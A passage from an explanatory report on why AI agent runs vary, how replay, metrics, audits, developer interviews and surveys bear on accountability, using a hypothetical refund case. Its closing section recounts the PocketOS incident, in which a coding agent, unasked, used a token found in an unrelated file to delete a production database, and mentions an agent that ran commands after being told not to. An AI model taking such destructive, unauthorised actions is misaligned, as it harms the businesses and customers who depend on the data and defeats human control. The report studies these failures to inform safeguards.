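where sᵢ is the token's score and T is the temperature. If "refund" scores 2, "refuse" scores 1 and no other token has a chance, the routine draws "refund" 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At temperature zero it always takes the highest score, which engineers call greedy decoding. Fixing the *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random draws, also removes the randomness of sampling.

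Greedy decoding would always give the same text if the scores were always the same. But computers round their results, so the order of an addition can change the sum. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6
```

Each score comes from a very large number of such additions, and their order can depend on how many requests the server processes together in one batch. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab called this the main reason hosted models vary, since the batch size changes with the load on the server. E cannot control the other customers' traffic. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by the same company in which 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model produced 80 different texts.

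Rounding can change which token is chosen only when two tokens have almost the same score, but the chosen token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes a programming task in which two runs of the same model at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". One agent then looked in a single file, inserted its new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

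A supplier may also run a model incorrectly. Karvonen's team mentions a fault at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks and prevented the service from choosing the most likely tokens. They also cite an evaluation of companies that host Kimi K2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Some hosts' versions were only 61% to 72% similar to a reference version in how they called tools. A new run through A's service could therefore go differently even if A has not changed the model.

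Tools' replies vary between runs because their data change. For example, if E repeats the refund, C may reject the call because it has already refunded that order. Many experiments leave out this variation. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used tools that always gave the same reply, and acknowledges that this may overestimate consistency in real use.

Memory is a problem because one run can change the conditions for the next. If B's software stores "refund paid for order 10482", the second attempt starts from a different prompt. There is little evidence on how much variation memory adds. *MemCode* (2026), which presents a memory system for agents, reports six repetitions of a 1,540-question test, using GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero. The number of correct answers stayed between 1,199 and 1,212. Individual answers varied more than these totals suggest. Between two of the runs, the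 total rose by 11 while accuracy on questions that combine several facts fell from 64.9% to 62.8%. The test covers writing to memory, answering and automatic grading together, so it can't show how much of the variation came from memory.

### How small differences build up

Variation multiplies over a run. With 50 independent steps that each repeat with probability 0.99, the whole run repeats with probability

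0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

For this to reach 0.95, each step in E would have to repeat with a probability of about 0.999. Real steps are not independent, because an agent that takes a different path faces different decisions afterwards. It may also reach the same result by another route.

Whether a step counts as repeated depends heavily on what E compares. The exact text almost never repeats. Bjarnason and colleagues found that pairs of runs always diverged within the first 1% of their length. For the model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 with greedy decoding (temperature zero), so greedy decoding delayed the divergence but did not prevent it.

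When an agent repeats a task, its actions stay the same more often than its wording. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* reports an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tool calls per ten runs, depending on the condition, across 1,140 recorded runs. Many of those sequences differed only in the order of a few calls. Proprietary models were consistent across all types of task, while Llama 3.3 70B was noticeably less consistent on ambiguous tasks and on tasks that combined several tools. More consistent behaviour was also associated with more correct results.

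Some tasks are much less stable. In *AgentReplay*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B two programming tasks 50 times each, with greedy decoding. On one task, 31 of the 50 runs got stuck in unproductive loops of tool calls and text, and the longest run produced 7.67 times the average output. No runs got stuck on the other task. E therefore can't assume that a consistency figure for one kind of request applies to another.

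### Two claims about whether models are deterministic

Researchers disagree about how repeatable model output is. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) states that the output of hosted models varies even at temperature zero. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026), which proposes a scheme for signing agents' records, calls model output "nearly deterministic" and cites two experiments as evidence. Both experiments ran on hardware the experimenters controlled.

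In DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues generated text with three open-weight models and then recomputed it with the same seed on various GPUs (the processors that run most models). Over 98% of the tokens matched. However, they recomputed each token from the text that the original run had already produced, so a mismatch could not affect later tokens. If each token matched independently with probability 0.98, a 200-token reply would match completely only about 2% of the time, so nearly every reply could still differ somewhere. The high match rate is also weak evidence that nothing has changed, because over 95% of tokens often matched even when the researchers had deliberately introduced a minor fault.

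The other experiment comes from a company that sells verifiable AI computation. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) fixed the GPU type, the software versions, the seed and the order of every addition, and got identical results in 10,000 runs on two servers. Results from two different generations of GPU never matched, but the comparison included the scores as well as the text. The scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text may often have been the same. During testing, they also traced some variation to faulty memory chips.

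Zhou's own measurements contradict the general claim. Zhou tested nine models from seven suppliers through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to the companies that host the models. At temperature zero, the average character-by-character match between repeated replies ranged from 0.987 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.169 for Kimi K2.5. The overall average was 0.538, compared with 0.114 for replies from different models. This measure penalises rewording heavily; a measure of shared words gave 0.710. The exact values need some caution, because 100 prompts repeated ten times on nine models would require 9,000 calls and Zhou reports 5,400. However, a counting error is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

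An experiment with medical agents does the most to reconcile the two claims. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent each of several prompts 20 times to two small models on their own GPU. When the GPU handled one request at a time, each of the 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting that used greedy decoding gave 20 identical replies. When the team sent other requests at the same time, the replies varied in 4 of the 12 combinations. The models, machine and settings had not changed, so the other requests caused the variation. The variation was small. In the case the team describes, the three versions of the reply named the same medical action in different words.

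| Experiment | Who controlled the hardware | What had to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alves and colleagues | The company that ran the test | Scores and text, to the last bit | All of 10,000 runs on one GPU type |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The researchers | The next token, given the same text so far | Over 98% of tokens |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | The researchers | The whole reply | 12 of 12 combinations served singly, 8 of 12 with other traffic |
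| Zhou | The hosting companies | The characters of the whole reply | Average match from 0.169 to 0.987 |

Each claim is true under the conditions it came from. A model repeats its output when the hardware, software and batching stay the same, but a hosted service normally keeps none of these constant for an individual customer. E buys A's model as a hosted service, so Shah's description is the one that applies to the refund.

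### How consistently agents succeed

If exact repetition is out of reach, E can still measure how often the agent gets a case right. Two common measures start from m runs of a task, of which c succeed, and imagine drawing k of those runs at random. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of the k succeeded. *pass^k* is the probability that all of them did:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose the agent correctly refuses a late refund in 8 of 10 runs. Then pass@5 is 1, because any five runs include at least three correct ones, while pass^5 is 56/252 ≈ 0.22. A programmer who can keep the best of five attempts may care about pass@5. E cares about pass^5, because every customer's refund counts.

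Bjarnason and colleagues measured both on 500 programming tasks, with three open-weight models and two sets of control software, at two temperatures each. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. In one of their setups, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Devstral-2, a stronger model, reached 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, DeepSWE-preview would have solved only 0.5% of them five times in a row. The actual 15.5% is much higher because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others rarely. Likewise, E may fail most of the time on one type of request without this showing in its average error rate.

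Scores on the whole test varied by 2.2 to 6 percentage points between runs. The researchers recommend about nine runs per agent to reliably detect a two-point improvement, and about 36 to detect a one-point improvement. If B announces that an update has made its software two points more reliable, E should find out how many runs the comparison used.

A stable score can also hide unstable actions. Bellibatlu and colleagues had two small open-weight models order tests, record measurements and prescribe drugs in a simulated patient record system, running each task five times with the same setup. With one of the models at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed an order in at least one run for 43 of the 50 tasks, and in all 43 the orders differed between runs. In 26 of them, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. In one task, it recorded the same blood pressure as "118/77", as 118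 and as 77. Yet in 22 of the 43 tasks, the benchmark marked all five runs as failures. For E, paying a late refund to the right customer and paying it to a stranger would both count as failures, but they would need different fixes.

These rates don't carry over to stronger systems. The two models were small and compressed to fit on a single GPU, and neither ever passed a task in all five runs while changing the substance of its order. Bellibatlu's team says that a frontier model might show none of this variation. E has to measure its own system, and for rare errors that takes many runs. Zhou uses a standard formula for this: if n independent runs contain no failure, then with confidence 1 − α the failure rate is at most

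1 − α^(1/n).

After 100 clean runs, E can be 99% confident that the rate is below 4.5%. E needs 228 clean runs to rule out a rate of 2% with the same confidence.

### Recording a run and replaying it

*Record and replay* avoids the randomness. The control software saves every model output and tool reply during a run and reuses them when it runs again. Pan and colleagues use a variant in which the model still does all its computation but must output the recorded tokens. They wanted to compare the speed of different servers on identical work, and the variation in running time on their two tasks fell from 26% and 115% of the average to about 1%. This kind of replay reproduces the agent's decisions but can't show what else the agent might do.

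Microsoft's Chronicle lets some parts run afresh. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, call each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route a *boundary*. Developers mark the boundaries with a line of code, and the program stores the input and output each time a run crosses one. In a *cut-point replay*, developers choose which crossings to execute live and take the rest from the record. E could use one to test a repair to the payment step:

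1. Load the recorded refund, including the database's reply and D's "low risk".
2. Supply the recorded model output that requests the payment.
3. Run a new version of the payment step, with a check on the return period, against a test copy of C's tool.
4. Confirm that the new version blocks the 400 euros.

Chawla and Koul tried the method on six recorded failures, each from a small agent that calls a model, then a tool, then the model again. In one, the tool used the order number as the refund amount, which would turn E's order 10482 into a payment of 10,482 euros. In all six cases, the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code and on harmless edits. A replay that took every result from the record could not test the repair, because it returned the old unsafe payment regardless of the new code. Full replays matched the record in all 20 repetitions, and recording added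 23 millionths of a second per crossing.

They also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Another 110 had no effect on the decision in the recorded case, and 31 changed only details that the tests ignore, such as a status label. None of the undetected changes allowed the recorded unsafe action. This is a good result for these incidents, but a recording tests only one input. A repair that blocks the recorded refund might still allow one for a different amount.

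The main limit is that the six agents used simulated models that always gave the same output. The perfect repetition therefore shows that Chronicle's storage and replay work, but not that it can reproduce a failure on a live hosted model. None of the agents used loops, retries or a second agent. Chronicle also can't control a call that developers forgot to mark. It detects missing or extra calls, but not reordered calls if their number stays the same.

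Shah's program, Causal Agent Replay, tries to find the step that caused a failure by experiment. Language models that only read the log often fail to identify this step. The program restores the exact input at a chosen step, has the same model choose again, lets the run continue to the end and repeats this many times. The difference in the failure rate measures the effect of that step.

Choosing again at one step also changes everything after it, which complicates the results. Suppose A's model requests the payment in 30 of 100 attempts after receiving "low risk". Redrawing its earlier request for the order record also redraws the payment decision, so the payment rate drops from 100% to 30% even though the request for the record was harmless. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which redrawing still makes a clear difference. Here that is the payment request, because redrawing the closing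 message can't undo the payment.

Shah tested the program on artificial systems whose causes he had built in. In a run of three steps, it identified the decisive one. In another test, the result was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and the program divided the credit using the same averaging as SHAP. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to a third, for a sum of 0.909 when the correct total was 0.91. These results confirm that the calculation works but don't show how well it works on real failures, because the program's demonstrations use only simulated tools. Redrawing also misses some causes. If A's model always pays once B's software has dropped the 30-day rule, letting the model choose again changes nothing. E would have to use a different function of the program, which edits the text the model receives.

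### Which kind of repetition each purpose needs

The experiments repeat three different things: the exact run, its outcome, or the distribution of outcomes over many runs. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, give a useful definition of a repeated outcome. They choose the properties of a result that matter to the process, written π, and treat two results y and y′ as equivalent if

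π(y) = π(y′).

For the refund, π might contain whether C paid, how much and to whom. Two runs that differ only in their closing messages are then equivalent, but a run that pays the wrong account is not equivalent to one that pays the right account. Choosing the contents of π takes care, because if E had included only "correct or incorrect", it would have made the same mistake as the medical benchmark.

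To debug an agent, a developer first needs the exact run, to see the input that led to the payment and test a repair against it. The developer then needs the distribution of possible runs, to check that the repaired system also behaves well when the model is free to answer differently. Huo's team makes the related point that, in testing, what counts as correct for an agent is often "distributional rather than point-valued", since several different answers may be acceptable.

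An auditor is more interested in whether the system follows its rules in general, so equivalent outcomes across a representative set of cases are more informative than identical text. Mandl and colleagues require a record of how each accepted result came about and why it passed the checks, together with the prompt, model version, settings, tools and permissions. They don't require an auditor to be able to reproduce every model call.

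A court deciding who bears the 400 euros would be judging a single past event, so the authentic record of that run would probably matter most. A new run that ends in a refusal doesn't prove that the original one did, and a replay only repeats what the record contains. If the parties dispute whether D's reply caused the payment, the useful evidence is the distribution of outcomes with and without that reply. E may be unable to produce that evidence if A has withdrawn the model version that handled the refund.

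### What E can freeze and what only a supplier can

| Source of variation | What E can fix, with B's help | What depends on another supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Temperature and seed, where A offers these settings | Whether A offers them |
| Rounding | Nothing, while A hosts the model | A's hardware, software versions and batching |
| Model changes | The choice of a dated version, if A sells one | Whether A keeps that version available and unaltered |
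| Tools and other agents | Saved replies; a test copy of the order database | Old versions of C's tool and D's agent, and D's data |
| Memory | A copy of the stored notes before each run | Any memory that a supplier keeps on its own servers |

The settings in the first row are becoming less dependable because, according to Shah, some current frontier models don't accept a temperature. Where the settings are available, they can also lower an agent's success rate. In one of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, setting the temperature to zero reduced DeepSWE-preview's success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, although it made no significant difference to Devstral-2.

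E could control the items in the second and third rows by running an open-weight model on its own machines. Alves and colleagues report that their fixed-order calculations kept 95% to 98% of the normal speed, so fixing the order need not slow the model much. But E would have to keep identical GPUs and software for as long as it wanted to repeat old runs, which would be hard for a shop. It would also give up the strongest models, because their suppliers don't release the weights. If E used an open-weight model on somebody else's servers, it could at least check for changes. Karvonen and colleagues could detect a heavily compressed version of a model from 300 tokens of output. Their method needs a trusted copy of the model, so it doesn't work if A keeps its weights secret.

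For many purposes, E can let the model's output vary but keep the handling of that output constant. Mandl's team proposes that an agent's result should take effect only after it passes a predefined check that stays the same from run to run. They cite an experiment in which checking an agent's plan against a fixed format before any tool call made most of the tested configurations fully reproducible. For the refund, a few lines of ordinary code could compare the delivery date with the request date and block the call to C if more than 30 days have passed. The agent might still request the payment in one run out of fifty, but the code would refuse it every time if the delivery date in the database is right.

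## Audits and interviews: what makers publish and what developers report

E has to know which version of A's model it uses before it can keep that version fixed. It also needs to know what its suppliers have tested and what their logs contain. Audits of public documents indicate how much of this a buyer can learn before signing a contract. Interviews and surveys add what people inside companies know or believe.

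### How the AI Agent Index chose its agents

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, document 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and screened them. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, pursue a complex goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change things outside the conversation and cope with loosely worded tasks. It also had to attract wide public interest or come from a large or prominent company. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could get and use without programming.

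The last condition excludes a system like E's, which deals only with a shop's customers. But 13 of the 30 agents are business products, such as Salesforce's Agentforce and HubSpot's Breeze, that companies can adapt to their own work. Another 12 are chat applications, and the other 5 mainly operate a web browser, a computer or a phone.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. The fields cover the maker, the model and tools, human control, identification and safety. Each researcher handled certain fields for every agent, which kept the standard consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public material and did not test how the agents behave. They gave the makers four weeks to correct the drafts. About 23% replied, and makers commented substantively on only 4 of the 30 entries.

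### What the makers disclose

| What the researchers looked for | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| A safety report on the agent itself | Found for 4 |
| Results of the maker's own safety tests | No disclosure for 25 |
| Safety tests by outsiders | Documented for 3; no information for 23 |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | No documented practice for 21 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can check | Published for 7 |
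| A cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
| Detailed action traces with visible reasoning | 10 |

Safety had the largest gaps. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%), compared with 17% of all fields. The four safety reports on agents come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which also make the underlying models. A deployer that buys its control software from a smaller company, as E does from B, may therefore find published tests of the model but no tests of the model and software together.

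Business products had 66% of their safety fields empty, compared with 44% for chat applications. Makers of business products tend to treat safety as a matter of data security and certification. A certificate that a supplier protects customer data is useful to E, but it doesn't show whether the agent pays refunds it should refuse.

The researchers recorded the underlying model and its version where they could, but they don't say how many makers disclose them. They report that nearly all the agents depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Nine business products let the customer choose among several suppliers' models, while HubSpot's product automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. E cannot repeat a run knowing only the model family, because each family includes many versions.

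Identification also matters to E because a customer could send her own agent to ask for the refund. Six of the 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests, which lets a website verify where they came from. Makers of business products generally leave it to the deployer to tell people they are dealing with an AI, so E would have to tell its own customers.

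Ten agents show users detailed traces, and another six show a summary of the reasoning without details of the tool calls. For many business products, the public documents don't make clear whether a customer can inspect an individual run, so E should settle this before it buys.

### What a missing document proves

An empty field in the Index is direct evidence of poor transparency but much weaker evidence about safety. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" where they found no public information, and "None" only where they confirmed that something doesn't exist. A maker may test its agent and keep the results private, or share them only with customers. The Index can't distinguish a company that withholds good evidence from one that has none, although the University of Cambridge's announcement of the research, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, describes developers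 as "withholding evidence" of safety practices.

The makers' silence is a small reason to suspect that some have few good test results, because a company with good results could easily have pointed to them. But companies ignore researchers' emails for many other reasons.

A complete entry does not prove that an agent is safe either. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, but for safety evaluations its entry cites the section on agentic misuse in the report on Claude Opus 4.5, a model Claude Code can run on. The entry also lists a cyber-espionage campaign as a known incident.

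The figures count agents, and some companies make several, so one company's change of policy could noticeably alter the totals. The AI Agent Index website lists 30 agents from 22 companies, including five from OpenAI. The figures are also almost a year old, and the researchers read documents only in English and Mandarin.

An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), also found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The two editions can't be used to tell whether disclosure has improved, because they used different criteria for choosing agents and only 9 of the 45 fields stayed the same.

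### Interviews with 35 developers at IBM

Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams. All had worked on reducing the risks of an agent product with a user interface, most often in customer support or information technology.

Each developer first filled in a questionnaire. They described their product, chose the three of eight principles (such as transparency, accountability and fairness) that concerned them most, and rated how relevant the risks under those principles were. The risks came from IBM's own AI Risk Atlas. An interview of about an hour followed, in which the developer

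1. recalled recent team discussions of a risk under each chosen principle;
2. ranked five risks, which the researchers had picked at random from those the developer rated as relevant, and explained the order;
3. drew a *bow-tie diagram* of one risk that the team had tried to reduce.

A bow-tie diagram has the risk in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Developers add preventive controls, which stop a cause from leading to the risk, and protective controls, which limit the damage afterwards. For an unjustified refund at E, part of the diagram might look like this:

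| Cause | Preventive control | Consequence | Protective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's software drops the 30-day rule | Insert the rule into every prompt | E loses 400 euros | Hold payments for a day so that staff can cancel them |
| A's model treats "low risk" as an approval | Have D add "return period not checked" | E can't explain the payment | Store every prompt and reply |

The exercise makes it obvious when a team has only controls that prevent harm or only controls that limit the damage. E's fraud check, for instance, was preventive, and E had nothing to limit the damage once C had paid.

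### What the developers were concerned about

Unexplainable or untraceable actions came up in 16 of the 35 interviews. One developer said clients in regulated fields needed a record of "each and every step" the agent took. Eight developers raised unclear accountability and eight raised reproducibility. Inaccuracy was the most common concern, raised by 19, and 14 worried about leaks of confidential or personal information.

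Lee and colleagues publish each developer's five risks, apparently in ranked order, since the order fits the explanations they quote. Of the 14 developers who listed accountability for the agent's actions, none put it first. Unexplainable and untraceable actions came first for 3 of the 15 who listed them, and reproducibility for 1 of 10. A leak of confidential or personal information came first for 13 of the 16 who listed one. Lee and colleagues conclude that developers paid less attention to users' privacy than to product risks, but these rankings suggest that developers took leaks very seriously, perhaps because clients would complain.

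Developers seem to value reproducibility mainly because it helps them fix faults, and traceability because it helps them keep users' trust. Thirteen developers showed users traces, sources or explanations for reasons like this. Eleven considered legal or financial penalties when ranking risks. All of these motives relate to the product's success, so a developer at D might have little reason to help E reconstruct a refund.

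### Who owns a risk in someone else's part

Fifteen developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed outside their own role. One worked on a system of several agents "built by different teams and aggregated", which made it hard to establish who was responsible when an action failed. Another depended on a tool with a security flaw that the tool's team didn't consider a priority, so the developer's own team had to look for a workaround. A third said they could make the agent as reproducible as possible, but that any remaining failure was "basically the organization's responsibility".

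All of this happened inside one company, where a manager could in principle have ordered the flaw fixed. E has no such authority over A, B, C and D, so its position is probably worse. The interviews also show, however, that the problem can arise within a single company. If E built everything in-house, it wouldn't have to negotiate contracts, but it would still have to decide which team is responsible for which part.

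Developers also disagreed about how responsible users are for an agent's mistakes. One considered the agent "just a tool for the office worker" and held the worker responsible if it doesn't work well. Another thought that an employer should not dismiss an employee for an agent's mistake. If an employee at E had approved the 400 euros after reading only "low risk", the two developers would probably have blamed different parties.

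### Predictability at the expense of flexibility

Fifteen developers made their agents less adaptable so that their behaviour would be more predictable and reproducible. They wrote parts of the agent's behaviour into ordinary code, limited the format of its replies or confined the agent to fixed paths. One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own database queries, which made the product more adaptable "at a cost of repeatability". By the time of the interview, the team had implemented the agent as a "predefined workflow".

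Lee and colleagues see a general tension in that companies add autonomy to make a product useful, and developers then remove some of it to control the risks. E faces the same choice with its refunds. A fixed date check would have stopped the late refund, but it would also block late refunds that E wants to make as exceptions, unless an employee steps in.

Other controls keep the agent flexible but add uncertainty. Fourteen developers checked the agent's work, often with a second model, and 17 worried that such controls were inconsistent. One said that adding a checking agent meant "introducing another point of failure". Ten lacked good ways to assess the risks. A developer of a legal agent said there was almost no way to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. E can tell more easily, because it can compare a delivery date with a written rule.

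Workload is a further obstacle. Twenty-two developers said that reducing risks added engineering work, and nine had postponed some of that work because of time pressure.

### How much the counts can show

These numbers are counts of developers who mentioned something, so 16 of 35 raising untraceable actions doesn't mean that 46% of IBM's agents, or of their actions, are untraceable. A developer may raise a problem because the team has just solved it, or not mention one because nobody has noticed it. On predictability, for example, nearly twice as many developers restricted adaptability as raised reproducibility as a risk.

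The questions also influenced the answers. Twenty developers chose transparency and explainability as one of their three topics, and 17 chose accountability. The interviewer asked them directly about a risk of that kind but didn't prompt those who chose other topics. In the ranking task, developers who hadn't picked accountability couldn't rank it. Developers still raised three risks that IBM's list doesn't fully cover: agents that break their instructions, errors that build up, and delays that build up.

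The sample comes from a single company that has an AI ethics board and its own governance software. Everyone interviewed had already worked on agent risks, so they were probably more aware of them than most developers are. The three people who coded the interviews worked for IBM at the time, although colleagues from outside the company helped to develop the categories. The study is good evidence of how these difficulties arise in real products, but estimating how common they are would require a broader sample and a check of the systems themselves.

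### Whom organisations hold responsible

Surveys cover more organisations but in less depth, and many are about AI in general. The professional association ISACA (2026) polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, security, privacy and related fields. When asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer and 13% the chief information security officer, while 20% didn't know.

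*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports a survey of 514 security chiefs by IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, a recruitment firm. Between 15% and 19%, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable for AI governance. The accountable executive was most often the security chief in companies with revenue below $1 billion (26%), the chief information officer in those between $1 billion and $10 billion (38%), and a head of AI in larger ones (22%).

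In both surveys, a substantial minority of organisations have no clear answer. The others give different answers, which is not a problem in itself. E could make its head of customer service responsible for refunds while another shop chooses its finance director, as long as everyone involved knows who it is. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, notes a similarly wide range across studies, some of which point to the vendor. Bramwell (2026), in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*, reports that managers in a Wharton study also said it was unclear who should be responsible.

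The people held responsible for AI systems often lack full control of them. *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026) reports an IBM survey of 2,000 technology executives, in which two-thirds of chief information and technology officers said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. *CIOs get the blame when AI agents get it wrong* (Kervin, 2026) reports a survey by the software company 8x8, in which 52% of technology leaders held the chief information officer accountable for agents' errors, even when someone else controlled the agents. IBM and 8x8 both sell technology to businesses, so the exact percentages deserve some scepticism, but the pattern fits what IBM's developers said about components they didn't own.

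How a company describes an agent may also affect whom people blame. According to Success, the researcher Wiles and her team gave 1,261 managers documents with planted errors to review. They told one group that an AI tool had produced the documents, another that a human colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. They counted 813 responses as reliable.

BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that when researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors, individual accountability fell by 9 percentage points and accountability attributed to the AI rose by 8 points. But Success reports that differences across the full sample were small, and that monitoring fell sharply only among managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee. The effect may therefore be limited to such companies. They are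 not rare, since MIT IDE, a research group, reports that 31% of the managers surveyed said they already describe AI as a teammate or employee. An AI can't repay 400 euros, so when blame moves from people to the agent, the customer or the shop has nobody to claim the money from.

### Whether organisations can reconstruct what an agent did

In ISACA's poll, 43% of respondents were completely or fairly confident that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to leadership or regulators. More than half (56%) didn't know how quickly they could stop an AI system after a security incident. Only 36% said that people approve most AI-generated actions before they take effect, so many organisations would depend on records to find out what had happened.

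These answers measure confidence, which could be higher or lower than actual ability. An auditor might be confident because the organisation keeps logs, but may never have tried to match them with a supplier's logs. A better survey would ask each organisation to pick one past action by an agent and reconstruct it within a week.

The surveys that ask specifically about agents' records come mostly from companies that sell security or monitoring products, so they deserve little weight. TrueFoundry, which sells a central gateway for AI systems, surveyed more than 200 business AI leaders and found that 76% lacked unified logging across models and agent workflows, according to TechIntelPro's *TrueFoundry* (2026). *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a survey of 300 business leaders by Arkose Labs, a security company, in which only 26% were very confident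 that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

Stojan also cites a Cloud Security Alliance note, based on vendor-sponsored surveys, which reports that 68% of organisations can't reliably distinguish agents' activity from people's in their logs. The note also reports that 43% use shared accounts for agents and 31% let agents operate under a person's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* gives the same two percentages, probably from the same survey, so it adds no independent support.

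The percentages are doubtful, but E can easily check whether it has the reported problem. If B's software pays refunds through an account that E's staff also use, C's log will show that the 400 euros left the account, but not whether the agent or an employee sent them.

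## Incident reports: a deleted database and a late notification

Public reports describe two incidents from 2026 in enough detail to apply the five questions. In April, a programming agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company. In June, an OpenAI model got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency that runs the portal learned about it almost three months later.

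### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies and similar businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. The fullest account comes from its founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The company used Cursor, a programming tool that provides an agent's control software, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Its database ran at Railway, a hosting company. In the terms of the refund example, PocketOS was the deployer, Anthropic supplied the model, Cursor the control software and Railway the tool. Crane describes the following sequence:

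1. The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tries out changes before customers see them. It ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. To fix the mismatch, the agent set out to delete a *volume*, a unit of storage at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a way to authorise the deletion and found an access token, which works like a password, in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains.
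4. It sent Railway a single deletion request with the token. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, the live one that customers depended on.
5. The backups stored in the volume went with it. The newest other copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds, and Crane wrote to Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes. The next morning, people came to collect rental cars from businesses that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping these businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

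Sources differ on the date of the deletion. Lushbinary's *AI Agent Production Guardrails* (2026) gives 25 April, and the OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is dated 27 April. Crane's own post points to Friday 24 April, since he wrote it on a Saturday, says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, and calls 23 April the day before the incident.

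### Four parties and their shares of the blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He argues that Cursor advertises protection it doesn't deliver. Cursor's documentation describes guardrails that can stop commands from destroying a live system, and a "Plan Mode" that limits an agent to reading until a person approves its plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a user told an agent not to run anything, but it ran more commands. A Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug in Plan Mode. Crane does not say whether PocketOS had either feature switched on. His evidence better supports the narrower claim that written safety rules in the agent's instructions did not prevent the deletion.

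Crane considers Railway's failures arguably worse. Railway deleted a live volume on a single request, kept backups in the same volume as the data, and issued tokens that could do almost anything. More than 30 hours later, it still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. He also complains that Railway's chief executive had not responded publicly, although his post quotes the chief executive's reply that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

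Many readers blamed Crane instead. One reply in sungkhum's thread on Railway's user forum, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, says that anyone who doesn't leave the key to a live system in a random file should be fine. The Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the outage partly to a decision to give an agent access to the live system. Commenters elsewhere asked why PocketOS had no recent backup outside Railway.

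The criticism about backups seems the most justified. According to Railway's documentation, which Crane quotes, wiping a volume deletes all its backups, so PocketOS could have known this beforehand. The criticism about access is only partly fair. By Crane's account, nobody deliberately gave the agent access to the live system; it was working on a task in staging and found the token by itself. PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, but Crane says he did not know how much the token allowed.

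| Party | What it could have done beforehand | Its public response |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Keep the token out of the agent's reach; keep a recent backup elsewhere | Blamed Cursor and Railway; contacted lawyers |
| Cursor | Hold back any deletion request until a person approves it | No reply in Crane's or Railway's account |
| Anthropic | Train the model to stop and ask before deleting data | No reply in Crane's or Railway's account |
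| Railway | Delay every deletion, however the request arrives | Recovered the data and changed its system |

Crane left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later post. These two accounts include no reply from Cursor or Anthropic, though either company may have given one.

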